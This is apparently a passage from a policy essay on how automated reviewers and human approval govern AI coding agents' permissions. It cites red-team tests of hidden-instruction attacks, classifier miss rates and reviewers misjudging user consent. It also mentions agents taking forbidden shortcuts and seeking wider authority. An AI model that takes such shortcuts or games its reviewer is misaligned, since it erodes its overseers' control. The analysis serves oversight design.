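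Defenders can reply that an automated reviewer is much easier to test than a person, and that outsiders can do the testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier for two weeks and recommended improvements. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on Apollo's attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen.

Another outside test shows how easily people can credit the wrong safeguard. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in outside content could take over an agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT model under Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode's safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

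#### Whether the agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes

A reviewer built on a similar model may share the agent's blind spots, and neither company has published a measure of this overlap. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents a bad argument from persuading it, but both models might still misunderstand the same command. A user could reduce the risk by using another company's model as the reviewer.

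OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands, and the company warns users not to treat Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Auto-review also never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

#### Who sets the reviewer's policy

Someone has to write the policy that an automated reviewer applies. Claude Code's classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users can change these rules, add exceptions and list the services they trust. By default, the classifier treats only the project's own repository as trusted. If a company adds a careless exception, it gives every agent it runs standing authority that none of them requested.

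The policy can't settle every case, because the reviewer also has to judge what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. The user might have said "clean up the PR", for example, without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. Or the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one-off approval as standing authority.

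#### What the companies leave to people

Both companies still send some decisions to people. Claude Code leaves forbidden actions to the user. After repeated blocks it prompts the user, or stops if it is running where nobody can answer. Anthropic also recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Codex stops after repeated refusals, and users decide which files and networks the sandbox allows.

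Claude Code's automated reviewer decides whether to allow an agent's actions, but it normally blocks changes to the agent's own permissions, which are on the default block list.

### Forbidding the request

One reason to forbid expansion requests is that asking gives the system power over the decision. It chooses when to ask, drafts the rule and can ask repeatedly. In Romer and Rosenthal's model of referendums, control over the proposal was enough to move the outcome far from what voters wanted. Another reason is that a request is weak evidence that the system is ready for more authority. The people in charge can learn which limits are too tight from a log of blocked actions. If all this is true, they lose little by forbidding requests and can review the limits when they choose.

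Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would put part of this into practice, although they don't suggest banning requests. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may operate at, given its model, its tools and the setting it works in. A government agency, a non-profit or a company independent of the developer would issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The certifier would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new setting.

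Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores too low, a person gives it approvals on the next attempt, then advice, and so on until it passes. The less help it needs, the higher its level. But an agent can finish its tasks without help and still do harm along the way, so a certifier would need separate tests for harm.

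With certificates, the request would still come from an interested party, since the developer applies for them and writes the autonomy case. But it would be reviewed by someone with time to examine it, rather than by a user in the middle of other work. The drawback is speed, because a coding agent works in a new setting in every project and developers replace models often, so a certifier could spend much of its time on renewals.

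A complete ban on asking would also stop the agent from reporting what it knows about its own limits. A log shows that the sandbox blocked a command 14 times, but it may not show why the agent needed the command or whether another would have worked. The ban could even make agents less safe, since two of the models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took far fewer forbidden shortcuts once they had an approved way to report a problem.

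Forbidding requests would not stop people from granting too much authority. Claude Code users already write broad permission rules without being asked, and some Codex users chose full access over constant prompts.

A narrower ban, which lets the agent report a problem but not propose a remedy, answers most of these objections. The agent might say that the sandbox had blocked network access three times and that the tests could not finish, and let the user decide whether to change anything. Its report could still be selective, but the user could compare it with the log. The user would have to write any new rule, however, and could easily make it too broad. A separate program could help by suggesting the narrowest rule that covers the blocked commands.

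### Routine actions and standing authority

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 experts from 13 countries addressed some of these questions in a report published that July. They accept that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. They note that Anthropic and Perplexity have both called approval fatigue a core weakness, and that Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions sent to a person. The experts recommend human decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. They also favour graduated autonomy, in which developers relax approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

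The report also finds that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often, so they don't simply stop supervising. It acknowledges that rules and regulation have not kept up with how companies grant and adjust autonomy. It tells developers to use performance data when they relax approvals, but leaves open whether an agent may ask for approvals to be relaxed.

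Automated review suits routine actions best, because most are harmless and there are too many for people to check well. A developer can also measure an automated reviewer on thousands of known cases, which is hardly possible with a person. People should still decide on the few actions that could do serious, irreversible damage, and they should have time to read each one.

Automated review also gives users less reason to accept a broad standing rule, because they no longer face a prompt every minute. But an automated reviewer shouldn't grant such a rule itself, because that requires deciding how far the user's consent extends, which is what Anthropic's classifier is worst at judging.

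Strengthening human confirmation makes more sense for standing authority. Requests for it are rare enough for users to spend a few minutes on each. The user could first say what the agent should be able to do, then see the draft beside a list of what it would allow in this project. In an organisation, a second person could write their own answer without seeing the first. Seeded checks would work better across a whole company than for one user, who may see too few real requests to justify planting false ones.

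The ban fits a smaller group of changes: raising an authority ceiling, loosening the reviewer's policy or replacing the reviewer. A bad decision on one of these would weaken the checks on later decisions, so the losses could resemble those in the right-hand column of the table, where a weak reviewer does worse than a flat refusal. The system could report relevant facts, but a person or an outside body should start the review. Utah's acne pilot comes close to this, since the company, not the software, applies to move up a stage and the state decides. Individual developers have no regulator to decide for them, so many will keep whatever ceiling the agent's maker chose.
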